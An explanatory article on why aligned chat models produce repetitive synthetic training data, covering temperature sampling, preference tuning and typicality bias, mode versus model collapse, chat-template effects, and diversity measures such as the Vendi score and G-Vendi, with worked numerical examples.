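# Low diversity in synthetic training data generated by aligned chat models

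## Language models as writers of training data

Synthetic data is text that a language model writes and developers use to train language models. Developers use it when human examples are scarce or expensive, and the amounts are now very large. The data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text for Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee AI (Sirovatka, Jaghouar et al., *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). About 6.5 trillion of those tokens came from rewriting existing web pages.

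The models that write synthetic training data are usually chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They are convenient because they roughly follow instructions. They also tend to repeat the same few ideas and phrasings, so a dataset of a hundred thousand items can be far less varied than its size suggests.

### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that came next in human text. To write something new, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The same prompt can give different answers because of this random drawing, which is called sampling.

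The program can reshape the probabilities before each draw with a setting called temperature. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the program draws it with probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose the text so far is "Maria sells" and the model gives "cookies" a probability of 60%, "lemonade" 30% and "tractors" 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

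Raising the temperature makes output more varied but also less coherent, because most of the vocabulary is wrong at any given point and a high temperature raises the odds of all of it. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) looked for the highest temperature at which chat models still wrote coherent data, and settled on 1.0 for Llama models and 1.2 for GPT-4o. A related setting, nucleus sampling, cuts off the unlikely tail by drawing only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. The survey *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* describes Unnatural Instructions, a 2022 dataset whose makers wanted surprising tasks with predictable answers, so they used nucleus sampling at 0.99 to generate the tasks and greedy decoding to answer them.

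### From base model to chat model

A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model, and it only continues text. If it is given an instruction, the most likely continuation may be another instruction, or rambling. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-3, an early base model from OpenAI, mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant and repetitive text and ran on without stopping. A base model can still be used to write training data if the prompt is set up so that the desired text is a natural continuation, as a fourth maths problem is after three others.

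In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) uses "post-training" for everything that happens to a model after pretraining. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, called demonstrations, and train the model to predict the response from the prompt, token by token, much as in pretraining. This teaches the model to answer questions instead of continuing them.

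Preference tuning comes next in many recipes. People, or a model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the chat model so that its answers score well. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives a formula for the goal, which amounts to making this quantity as large as possible:

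$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(y \mid x) - \ln q_0(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $R$ is the reward, or how much people would like that answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's answers to them. $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and $q_0(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a fixed reference model, typically the same model before this stage. The second term penalizes drift from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward is computed for each answer separately, so a hundred near-copies of a good answer receive as much reward as a hundred different good answers, and only the penalty discourages the near-copies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of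 the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer by comparing the final number or running the code's tests, so there is no need to predict human preferences. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has the model attempt each problem, often several times, and makes the successful attempts more likely. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers chose this method over RLHF because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous programmatic check, which avoided the noise of a reward model. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes, reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes."

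The term "chat model" covers models trained in rather different ways, so a finding about one may not hold for another. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning, while the recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps a reward-model stage for open-ended quality, where no checker exists.

### One dataset, from prompt to student

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school maths word problems with worked solutions, with about 7,500 problems for training and a separate set for testing. A developer who wants more problems like these to train a small model can have a language model write them. The model that writes the new problems is called the generator, and the small model that learns from them is called the student.

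Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) built several datasets this way in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*. They started with seed examples, which are real items included in the prompt to show the generator what to write. In each prompt, they gave GPT-4.1 one GSM8K problem and asked for a structurally similar rewrite. For example, a problem about a baker who sells trays of rolls might become one about a florist who sells buckets of roses. GPT-5 then wrote a step-by-step solution to each new problem.

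They varied the number of seeds. With $k$ of the $n$ problems in the original training set as seeds, they asked for $(n-k)/k$ rewrites per seed. Each seed gets 9 rewrites if a tenth of the problems are seeds, and 999 if one in a thousand is. The two datasets are nearly the same size, but the second consists of variations on only about seven problems.

A developer with little real data may have no choice but to generate training data with a model. Zhu and colleagues simulated that situation by putting only three examples in the prompt and collecting 1,000 problems. In the simplest version of this set-up, each request is independent of the problems already generated, so the model is equally likely to produce a given kind of problem every time. If one request in twenty yields a problem about a bakery, the dataset will contain around 50 of them. A kind of problem that turns up on average once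 in 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of not appearing at all.

The developer then filters out items that are malformed or, where solutions can be checked, have wrong solutions. The next step is to remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, *Self-Instruct* introduced a rule, since adopted by others, that keeps a new item only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every item already in the pool is below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts.

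It is worth trying the rule on a pair of maths problems:

- Maria has 12 apples and gives 5 to Tom. How many are left?
- Ben has 30 stickers and gives 8 to Ana. How many are left?

The two problems have 13 words each, and 8 of those words match in order, for a score of about 0.62. The filter keeps both, although they are easily recognized as the same problem. A filter like this catches copied wording, but generated datasets often repeat the same underlying content in different words.

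Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the remaining problems and solutions, then measured how often its final answers to the GSM8K test problems were correct. The fine-tuning is the same supervised procedure as before, except that a model wrote the demonstrations.

### From Self-Instruct to current practice

Using language models to write training data took its present form in December 2022 with *Self-Instruct*. The team wrote 175 tasks by hand and showed GPT-3, a base model, eight tasks at a time, six of their own and two from its earlier output, until they had about 52,000 instructions. In a sample of 200, only 54% were valid in every part, but fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data raised its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. Three months later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) kept the 175 seed tasks but replaced the generator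 with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. This produced 52,000 examples for under $500, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them performed about as well as text-davinci-003 in a small blind comparison (90 wins to 89). Much of the later work also used tuned models as generators. In 2023, Microsoft's phi-1.5 extended the practice to pretraining with 20 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents an open, entirely synthetic corpus for all of training.

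NVIDIA's report on its largest open model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), illustrates how developers now produce synthetic data. The team generated new questions and answers at scale from the training portions of many public datasets, then applied format checks, deduplication and task-specific filters. In a trial run on a related model, adding this data raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9, while average maths scores barely moved. For other data, the team used Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models to write factual questions from Wikipedia articles and legal questions from regulations and contracts. It also had a Qwen3 chat model rephrase one set of template-generated legal questions to increase their diversity. Other developers reuse such data, so patterns in the output of a few generators can reach many models. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, describes a model trained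 partly on an earlier NVIDIA dataset generated by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

In mode collapse, a single model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers when many would be valid. The mode of a distribution is its most common value. Anyone can look for mode collapse by sending one model the same open-ended prompt a hundred times and reading the results. Song links it to preference tuning, which can concentrate probability on a narrow set of preferred responses.

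Model collapse is the degradation of successive models, each trained on the output of the one before, so it can appear only after at least one round of training. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the usual pipeline as a loop in which the student can become the generator for the next round. Zhu and colleagues describe the danger as a drift toward the most probable outputs that reduces both performance and diversity.

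Mode collapse and model collapse can each happen without the other. A developer can train one student on the output of a badly mode-collapsed generator without training any further models on the student's output. Even a generator with no mode collapse will leave rare kinds of examples out of a finite dataset, and a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output, could lose them permanently. Papers do not always distinguish the two; Zhu and colleagues cite the same article on recursive training in support of both.

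Preference tuning is an obvious possible reason that chat models write such narrow datasets, but training on demonstrations and checkable rewards also changes which answers are likely, and the prompt and seeds matter too. If post-training is the cause, generating the data with a base model might help. However, a base model also makes more mistakes, and a varied dataset full of wrong solutions may be no better than a narrow one. It is also unclear how much narrow data harms a student model, and whether the harm grows when the student's own output is used to train the next model.

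## How a chat model's habits become a repetitive dataset

Preference tuning balances a high reward against closeness to the reference model. The best possible balance has an exact formula, which shows when tuning makes a model's output less varied and when it doesn't.

### The optimum of preference tuning

For a single prompt, the terms of the objective shorten to $q(y)$ for the model in training, $q_0(y)$ for the reference model and $R(y)$ for the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation attaches a multiplier $\lambda$ to that constraint and sets the derivative of the objective with respect to each $q(y)$ to zero:

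$$R(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{q(y)}{q_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $q(y)$ gives

$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, q_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer starts from its reference probability, which the formula multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by $\beta$, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 2.7. If the gap is $3\beta$, they rise by a factor of about 20. With a small $\beta$, slight differences in reward become large differences in probability.

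If all the valid answers have the same reward, the factor is the same for all of them, so the objective doesn't by itself change their relative probabilities. The tuned model can also still write any answer the reference model could. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats this as a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true only in the sense that no probability falls to zero, but a developer who generates ten thousand examples will probably never see a kind that turns up once in a million requests. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward. The penalty only counteracts that pressure, so developers have to set $\beta$ carefully.

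### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that equally good answers do not in fact get equal rewards, because people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward as

$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln q_0(y) + \epsilon.$$

$R_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is. The reference model's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is, since that model learned from a vast amount of human writing, and $\alpha$ is the weight raters give to typicality. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out. Substituting this reward into the optimum turns the typicality term into an extra power of $q_0$, because $e^{\alpha \ln q_0/\beta} = q_0^{\alpha/\beta}$:

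$$q^*(y) \propto q_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Among equally useful answers, the tuned model's probabilities are the reference model's raised to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescaled. If $\alpha$ is positive, the power is above 1, so likely answers become more likely and rare ones rarer, which is called sharpening. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, for example, the power is 2. Sharpening has the same form as sampling at a temperature below 1, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

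A more accurate reward model would not fix this, since even one that predicted raters' choices perfectly would reproduce their preference for typical text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), collecting more preference data doesn't remove the effect either.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. For each response, they computed the average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a logistic model that uses the difference in log-probability to predict which response was rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard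 error of 0.07. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied a response's odds of getting the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47, which would raise a 50% chance to about 59%.

The estimate of 0.57 can't be put directly into $1 + \alpha/\beta$, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the estimate uses an average per token. The two differ by a factor of the answer's length. The experiment is good evidence that $\alpha$ is positive, but it doesn't measure the power for any real model. Raters may also have been rewarding clarity, since equally correct answers can differ in quality and predictable text is often clearer.

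In four other preference datasets, the base model assigned the preferred response a higher probability 52% to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and the model. This evidence is weaker because Zhang and colleagues could not match most of those pairs for correctness. GPT-4 rated the responses in one of the datasets, so a preference for typical text there isn't a human preference.

Typicality bias is a plausible cause of narrow output, but probably not the only one, and narrowing can begin before preference tuning. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models can also be more diverse than the data they should imitate, depending on the model and the dataset.

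### What sharpening does to a dataset

Suppose that a reference model writes five kinds of maths problem, all equally good, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%. A developer asks for 100 problems in separate requests. A kind with probability $p$ is missing from all 100 with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, so the expected number of kinds in the dataset is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^{100}\right].$$

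This comes to about 4.6. If tuning squares the probabilities and rescales them, as it would with $\alpha = \beta$, the expected number falls to about 3.4.

| Kind of problem | Probability before | Chance of appearing in 100 | Probability after squaring | Chance of appearing in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 50% | almost 100% | 68.6% | almost 100% |
| Sharing food | 30% | almost 100% | 24.7% | almost 100% |
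| Travel times | 15% | almost 100% | 6.2% | 99.8% |
| Calendars | 4% | 98% | 0.44% | 36% |
| Tides | 1% | 63% | 0.03% | 3% |

Someone who reads a few problems from each model might not notice much difference, because the three common kinds are all still there and shopping problems go from half of the dataset to about two thirds. Almost all of the loss is among the rare kinds. This example has two rare kinds, but a real subject has many more.

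Generating more data is an inefficient way to recover the rarer kinds of problem. The average number of requests needed to see all five kinds at least once rises from about 105 before sharpening to about 3,650 after, and about 2,500 of the resulting problems are about shopping.

### Separate requests have no memory

A person with a list of the five kinds could cover them in five problems. Even without a list, someone who has just written three shopping problems will probably try something else. A chat model can do this to some extent within a single conversation, because its earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing. However, Zhang and colleagues found that quality drops if a single request asks for too many items, so developers who want thousands of examples spread them over many separate requests. Each request starts with a blank context, so the model can't avoid repeating what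 it wrote in earlier ones.

Lingo and Chhajer (2026) measured the result in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*. They asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI chat model, for five items 200 times, clearing the conversation after each request. They repeated this for three kinds of item: ideas for sustainable packaging, creative writing prompts, and exam questions in introductory biology and computer science.

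To find near-duplicates, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for identical texts and usually close to 0 for unrelated ones. They defined the collapse rate as the share of items in the last 50 batches that have a similarity above 0.85 to any item in the first 50 batches.

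The collapse rate was 4% for packaging ideas, 8.4% for writing prompts and 34% for exam questions. The 34% means that about 85 of the last 250 exam questions nearly repeated one of the first 250. Each figure comes from one run, though packaging ideas averaged 5.6% over three runs.

The model doesn't change between requests, so batch 200 comes from the same distribution as batch 1, and any two sets of 50 batches should overlap about as much as the first and last 50 do. The average distance from a new idea to the closest earlier one dropped to about 0.20 within 60 batches because each new idea had more earlier ones to land near. Lingo and Chhajer describe this as a progressive loss of diversity, which is a little misleading.

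The percentages also depend on the embedding model. With a different model and the same threshold, the collapse rate for packaging was only 0.8%. There is also no human comparison, and teachers who had to write 1,000 introductory questions would repeat themselves too, because the syllabus is limited. The ranking of the three subjects is easier to trust than the exact figures.

Some models repeat themselves much more than others. In a variant of the packaging test, Lingo and Chhajer asked for unusual ideas and rejected any that were too similar to an earlier one. They rejected 5.7% of GPT-5-mini's ideas and 30.1% of those from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

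### Repetition within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition in a much larger set of models. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, chose 100 as a test, and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1 and a nucleus threshold of 0.9. For the 25 models they report in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers paired at random from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

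Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. In a post about their own work, Zhang, Yu and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all telling the same joke about coffee. Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause, but suggest that developers may share data sources or train on one another's output. A developer who pools data from several generators may get less variety than expected.

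The similarity scores make the problem look worse than it is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers to the same request always share a topic, and usually a length and a tone. Random pairs share none of these, so they are a poor baseline. They instead used the original answers from 43 of the models to examine pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found two to three times as many pairs above 0.8 (61%), even with a sampling method meant to add variety. Part of the effect therefore remains when measured against the better baseline.

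Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model read the answers and label their ideas, without using embeddings. Of 2,150 answers to "Write a metaphor involving time", 90% compared time to a river and 4.5% to a thief, the next most common comparison. Weavers appeared in only about 3%, although Jiang and colleagues had described the answers as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. The answers contain one dominant idea and a long tail of rare ones, much as sharpening would produce.

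Time was an unusually repetitive topic. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors on twelve topics, the most common idea made up about 48% of the answers that the labeling model could classify. They also note that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has collected enough human answers to tell whether models are more repetitive than people. That missing comparison matters a great deal for the claim that chatbots will make human culture more uniform. It matters less to someone building a dataset, because a dataset in which nine in ten examples use the same idea is narrow even if people would have done the same.

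### Why a higher temperature is not enough

If each of the five kinds of maths problem were a single token, sampling at a temperature of 2 would exactly undo the squaring. But real problems are dozens of tokens long, and temperature acts on each token separately.

Many of those tokens are choices between almost equally likely words, such as "buys" or "gets", and at a slightly higher temperature the model switches freely between them. The idea of a problem often depends on a few tokens where one option is much more likely than the rest. If one option has a probability of 97% and the only other has 3%, the model still picks the first 95% of the time at a temperature of 1.2. So moderate increases in temperature tend to change the wording more than the idea.

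Larger increases cost coherence. Suppose that the model is about to choose a profession for a maths problem. "Baker" has a probability of 90%, nine other suitable professions have 1% each, and the last 1% is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens that make no sense there. The temperature formula gives:

| Temperature | Baker | Nine other professions | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 76% | 16% | 8% |
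| 1.5 | 40% | 18% | 43% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

The other professions gain a little at first, but then nonsense crowds them out.

The numbers in this example are made up, but Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found the same pattern in real models. They stopped a model partway through a text and tried its possible next tokens, starting with the most likely. For each token, they let the model complete the text greedily, then had a second model judge whether the result was valid. In a story-writing test with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, a few valid tokens held most of the probability. The other valid tokens ranked far lower, mixed in with invalid ones, and many were unlikely to appear at any temperature.

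Sampling methods that cut off the tail can't separate the two groups either. A strict cutoff discards good tokens, while a loose one lets in bad ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that these losses multiply. If $m$ positions in a text have this problem, and a cutoff rule keeps the whole text valid with probability at least $1-\delta$, then the share of valid texts it can still reach is at most

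$$(1-\delta)^{-C}\, e^{-cm}$$

for some positive constants $c$ and $C$. For instance, if a rule keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten positions, it can reach only about 11% of the valid texts. Larger models did slightly better in their tests, but the trade-off remained. The habits are easy to see in practice: 59% of the stories in one dataset written by GPT-4 begin "Once upon a time", and GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

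In experiments, raising the temperature has affected vocabulary more consistently than meaning. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which compares model-written English and Czech with human texts, found that vocabulary was at least as varied at a temperature of 1 as at 0 in every case but one. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied models that interact over many turns and found that meaning usually varied most at intermediate temperatures. At the highest setting, the text could degrade, so that the words changed but no new ideas developed.

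Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which drops any token that is much less likely than the most likely one. The finding that 61% of pairs were above 0.8 comes from this test. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p sampling had never been shown to increase diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. Some developers can't change the temperature at all. OpenAI did not let users set it for GPT-5-mini when Lingo and Chhajer ran their tests.

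### The effect of the chat template

Developers usually train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template, with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Chat services wrap every request in this template. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template makes the output less varied. They gave five small chat models the same instructions with and without the template, at the same temperature, on nine tasks such as completing stories and recommending books.

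Output was more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Removing the template doubled the average distance in meaning between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's completions of the same short story, from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, a model responded to 1,024 requests for a random news item. Nearly all the headlines were about science when the template was used, but they also covered sport, health and politics when it was removed.

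Yun and colleagues then tested different parts of the template. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. A version with just the plain words "user" and "assistant" gave more variety than the full template, but still clearly less than the bare instruction. Switching at random between several chat formats didn't help much either. The models' next-token probabilities were also more concentrated with the template, especially in the first few tokens, which often determine a text's topic. This is probably because anything resembling a chat triggers habits learned in post-training, while a bare instruction looks more like the ordinary text of pretraining.

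In these tests, unlike those with interacting models, raising the temperature reliably made the output more varied in meaning, but the gain was much smaller with the template.

These results concern the format around the request. Synthetic data work often requires a fixed layout for the answer, such as a form with named fields, but Yun and colleagues did not test the effect of this requirement.

Leaving out the template can make a model less accurate, and it is only possible when the developer controls the exact text that goes into the model. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template and tested it on GSM8K. It solved 39% of the problems with the template and 24% without it. Someone who left out the template when generating maths data with such a model would get more varied text, but also more wrong solutions to filter out.

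## Measuring the diversity of a generated dataset

One set of maths problems can be more diverse than another because it contains more kinds of problem, spreads its problems more evenly over those kinds, or contains kinds that differ more from one another. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, call these properties variety, balance and disparity, following an earlier framework that drew on ecology and economics. Sharpening reduces both balance and variety. No single number captures all three properties, and papers that report "diversity" often use quite different measures.

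### Wording

The oldest measures count repeated n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a dataset divided by the total number, so a score of 1 means that no n-gram repeats. Self-BLEU uses BLEU, a score from machine translation, to measure how many of each item's short n-grams also occur in the other items. The average over all items is high if the dataset is repetitive.

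The problems about Maria's apples and Ben's stickers contain 24 two-word sequences between them, of which 20 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.83. The score is high even though only the names, objects and numbers differ. Distinct-n also falls as a dataset grows, because phrases such as "how many" recur, so it is only useful for comparing datasets of similar size. These measures are quick to compute and good at exposing stock phrases like "Once upon a time", but like the ROUGE-L filter, they can miss similarities in structure when the wording differs.

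### Average similarity and the Vendi score

The usual way to compare meanings is to compute the embedding similarity of every pair of items and take the average. The trouble is that very different datasets can have the same average. Consider two sets of four problems:

- Set A contains two pairs of exact duplicates, and the two pairs have nothing to do with each other. Of the six possible pairs of items, two have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0.
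- Set B contains four different problems, and every pair has a similarity of 1/3.

The mean similarity is 1/3 in both cases, but a developer would much rather have set B, since half of set A is redundant.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that separates them. It starts from an $n \times n$ table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ items, with 1s on the diagonal. The next step is to divide $K$ by $n$ and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches certain special directions. These eigenvalues are never negative and they add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of different kinds of item in the dataset. The score is

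$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big),$$

where a term with $\lambda_i = 0$ counts as zero. Ecologists use the same formula, with the shares of each species in place of the eigenvalues, to get an "effective number" of species. If a dataset consists of $m$ equally common kinds that are completely unlike one another, and items of the same kind are identical, the score is exactly $m$.

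For set A, the table splits into two blocks of 1s:

$$K_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each block has eigenvalues 2 and 0. Dividing by 4 gives 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, so the score is $\exp(\ln 2) = 2$.

For set B, the table is $K_B = \tfrac{2}{3}I + \tfrac{1}{3}J$, where $I$ has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and $J$ consists entirely of 1s. The eigenvalues of $J$ are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so those of $K_B$ are $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{4}{3} = 2$ and three copies of $\tfrac{2}{3}$. Dividing by 4 gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and

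$$\text{Vendi}(B) = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 + 3\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}\ln 6\right) = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 12\right) = \sqrt{12} \approx 3.46.$$

Set A counts as two distinct items and set B as about three and a half.

Friedman and Dieng also point out that average similarity becomes less informative as diversity increases. If a large dataset contains $m$ equally common, unrelated kinds of examples, the average dissimilarity is about $1 - 1/m$. Doubling the number of kinds always doubles the Vendi score, but it raises average dissimilarity from 0.5 to 0.75 when $m$ goes from 2 to 4, and only from 0.99 to 0.995 when $m$ goes from 100 to 200.

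However, the Vendi score gives little weight to rare kinds. If the earlier generator's five kinds of maths problem are completely unlike one another, a large dataset generated before sharpening has a Vendi score of about 3.21. Removing all the tide problems, the rarest kind, only lowers the score to 3.07. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures with an adjustable order, which controls how much rare kinds count. At order zero they count as much as common ones, so removing the tide problems lowers the score from 5 to 4. Order zero works less well on real embeddings, because tiny differences between similar texts also count in full.

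Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based diversity measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how many broader domains the topics came from, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. The Vendi score's rank correlation with the correct order averaged 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. Graph entropy, which they compute from a network linking the embeddings, did best at 0.88. Mean pairwise distance (one minus the mean similarity) did noticeably worse, and they advise against using it.

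The results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance did poorly on variety and balance with the main model, but reasonably well with one of the alternatives. About 18% of the sentences checked by hand were not really about their assigned topic, which may have lowered all the scores. No measure responded to just one of the three components, so a change in a score doesn't show which components changed.

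### Counting known kinds

If a developer can list the kinds of example a dataset should contain, the most direct measure is coverage, the share of those kinds that appear in it. A classifier or a language model can assign each item to a kind. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly had a model label the ideas in metaphors about time. Unlike the Vendi score, coverage falls by a fifth if one of five kinds disappears, however rare it was.

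Coverage has the opposite weakness, because a kind with a single example counts as much as one with a thousand. It also ignores repetition within a kind. Friedman and Dieng found that some image generators reproduced every class in a labeled dataset, but their images were still less diverse than the originals. Coverage also can't detect that a kind of problem is missing if nobody thought to put it on the list.

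### Diversity in what the student learns

All of these measures depend on a choice of which differences matter. For training data, the differences that matter are those that change what the student learns. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, try to measure these directly with a score called G-Vendi.

When a model trains on an example, the training program computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight to make the desired answer more probable. If two examples have gradients that point in the same direction, training on one has roughly the same effect as training on the other. For a problem $x$ with solution $y$, Jung and colleagues take the gradient under a small existing model with weights $\theta$ and scale it to length 1:

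$$g(x,y) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \ln P_\theta(y \mid x)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \ln P_\theta(y \mid x) \rVert}.$$

A gradient has one number for every weight in the model, about half a billion in this case, so a random projection compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. G-Vendi is the Vendi score computed on these compressed gradients instead of on embeddings.

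They tested it by fine-tuning students on 300 subsets of two large synthetic pools, one of maths problems and one of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They then compared each measure with the students' performance on benchmarks unlike the training data. The rank correlations for maths, with 100,000 examples per subset, were:

| Measure | Rank correlation |
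|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 |
| Variety of reasoning skills, as labeled by language models | 0.81 |
| Vendi score of text embeddings | 0.75 |
| Mean dissimilarity of text embeddings | 0.75 |
| Variety of two-word sequences | 0.74 |

With the same embeddings, the Vendi score predicted performance no better than the simple average that Su and colleagues advise against. Replacing text embeddings with gradients made a much larger difference, although the advantage was smaller for inference (0.89, against 0.84 for the Vendi score of embeddings). So for predicting performance, the choice of what to compare seems to matter more than the formula that turns the comparisons into a score.

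A second experiment shows that text embeddings can miss diversity in reasoning. Jung and colleagues generated one maths dataset from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of people, used to vary the content), and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The seed-rich dataset has more kinds of reasoning, and the persona-rich one has more topics. In samples of 10,000 problems, the embedding-based Vendi score was higher for the persona-rich dataset (24.5 against 22.0), while G-Vendi was higher for the seed-rich one (63.2 against 51.9). The seed-rich dataset was also much better for training.

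A Vendi score of 24.5 for 10,000 problems doesn't mean that only two dozen of them are different, because maths problems get similar embeddings even when they require different reasoning. The embedding scores rose to about 31 for samples of 50,000, so Vendi scores are only comparable between datasets of the same size, measured with the same embedding model.

G-Vendi depends on the model that supplies the gradients. When Jung and colleagues used a base model instead of its instruction-tuned version, G-Vendi's correlation with performance on subsets of 10,000 problems fell from 0.90 to 0.77. An incorrect solution may also produce an unusual gradient and so count as extra diversity. Their experiments mostly avoid this problem by drawing all the subsets for a task from one pool, which keeps quality roughly constant, but a developer comparing two generators can't assume that their data is similar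 in quality.

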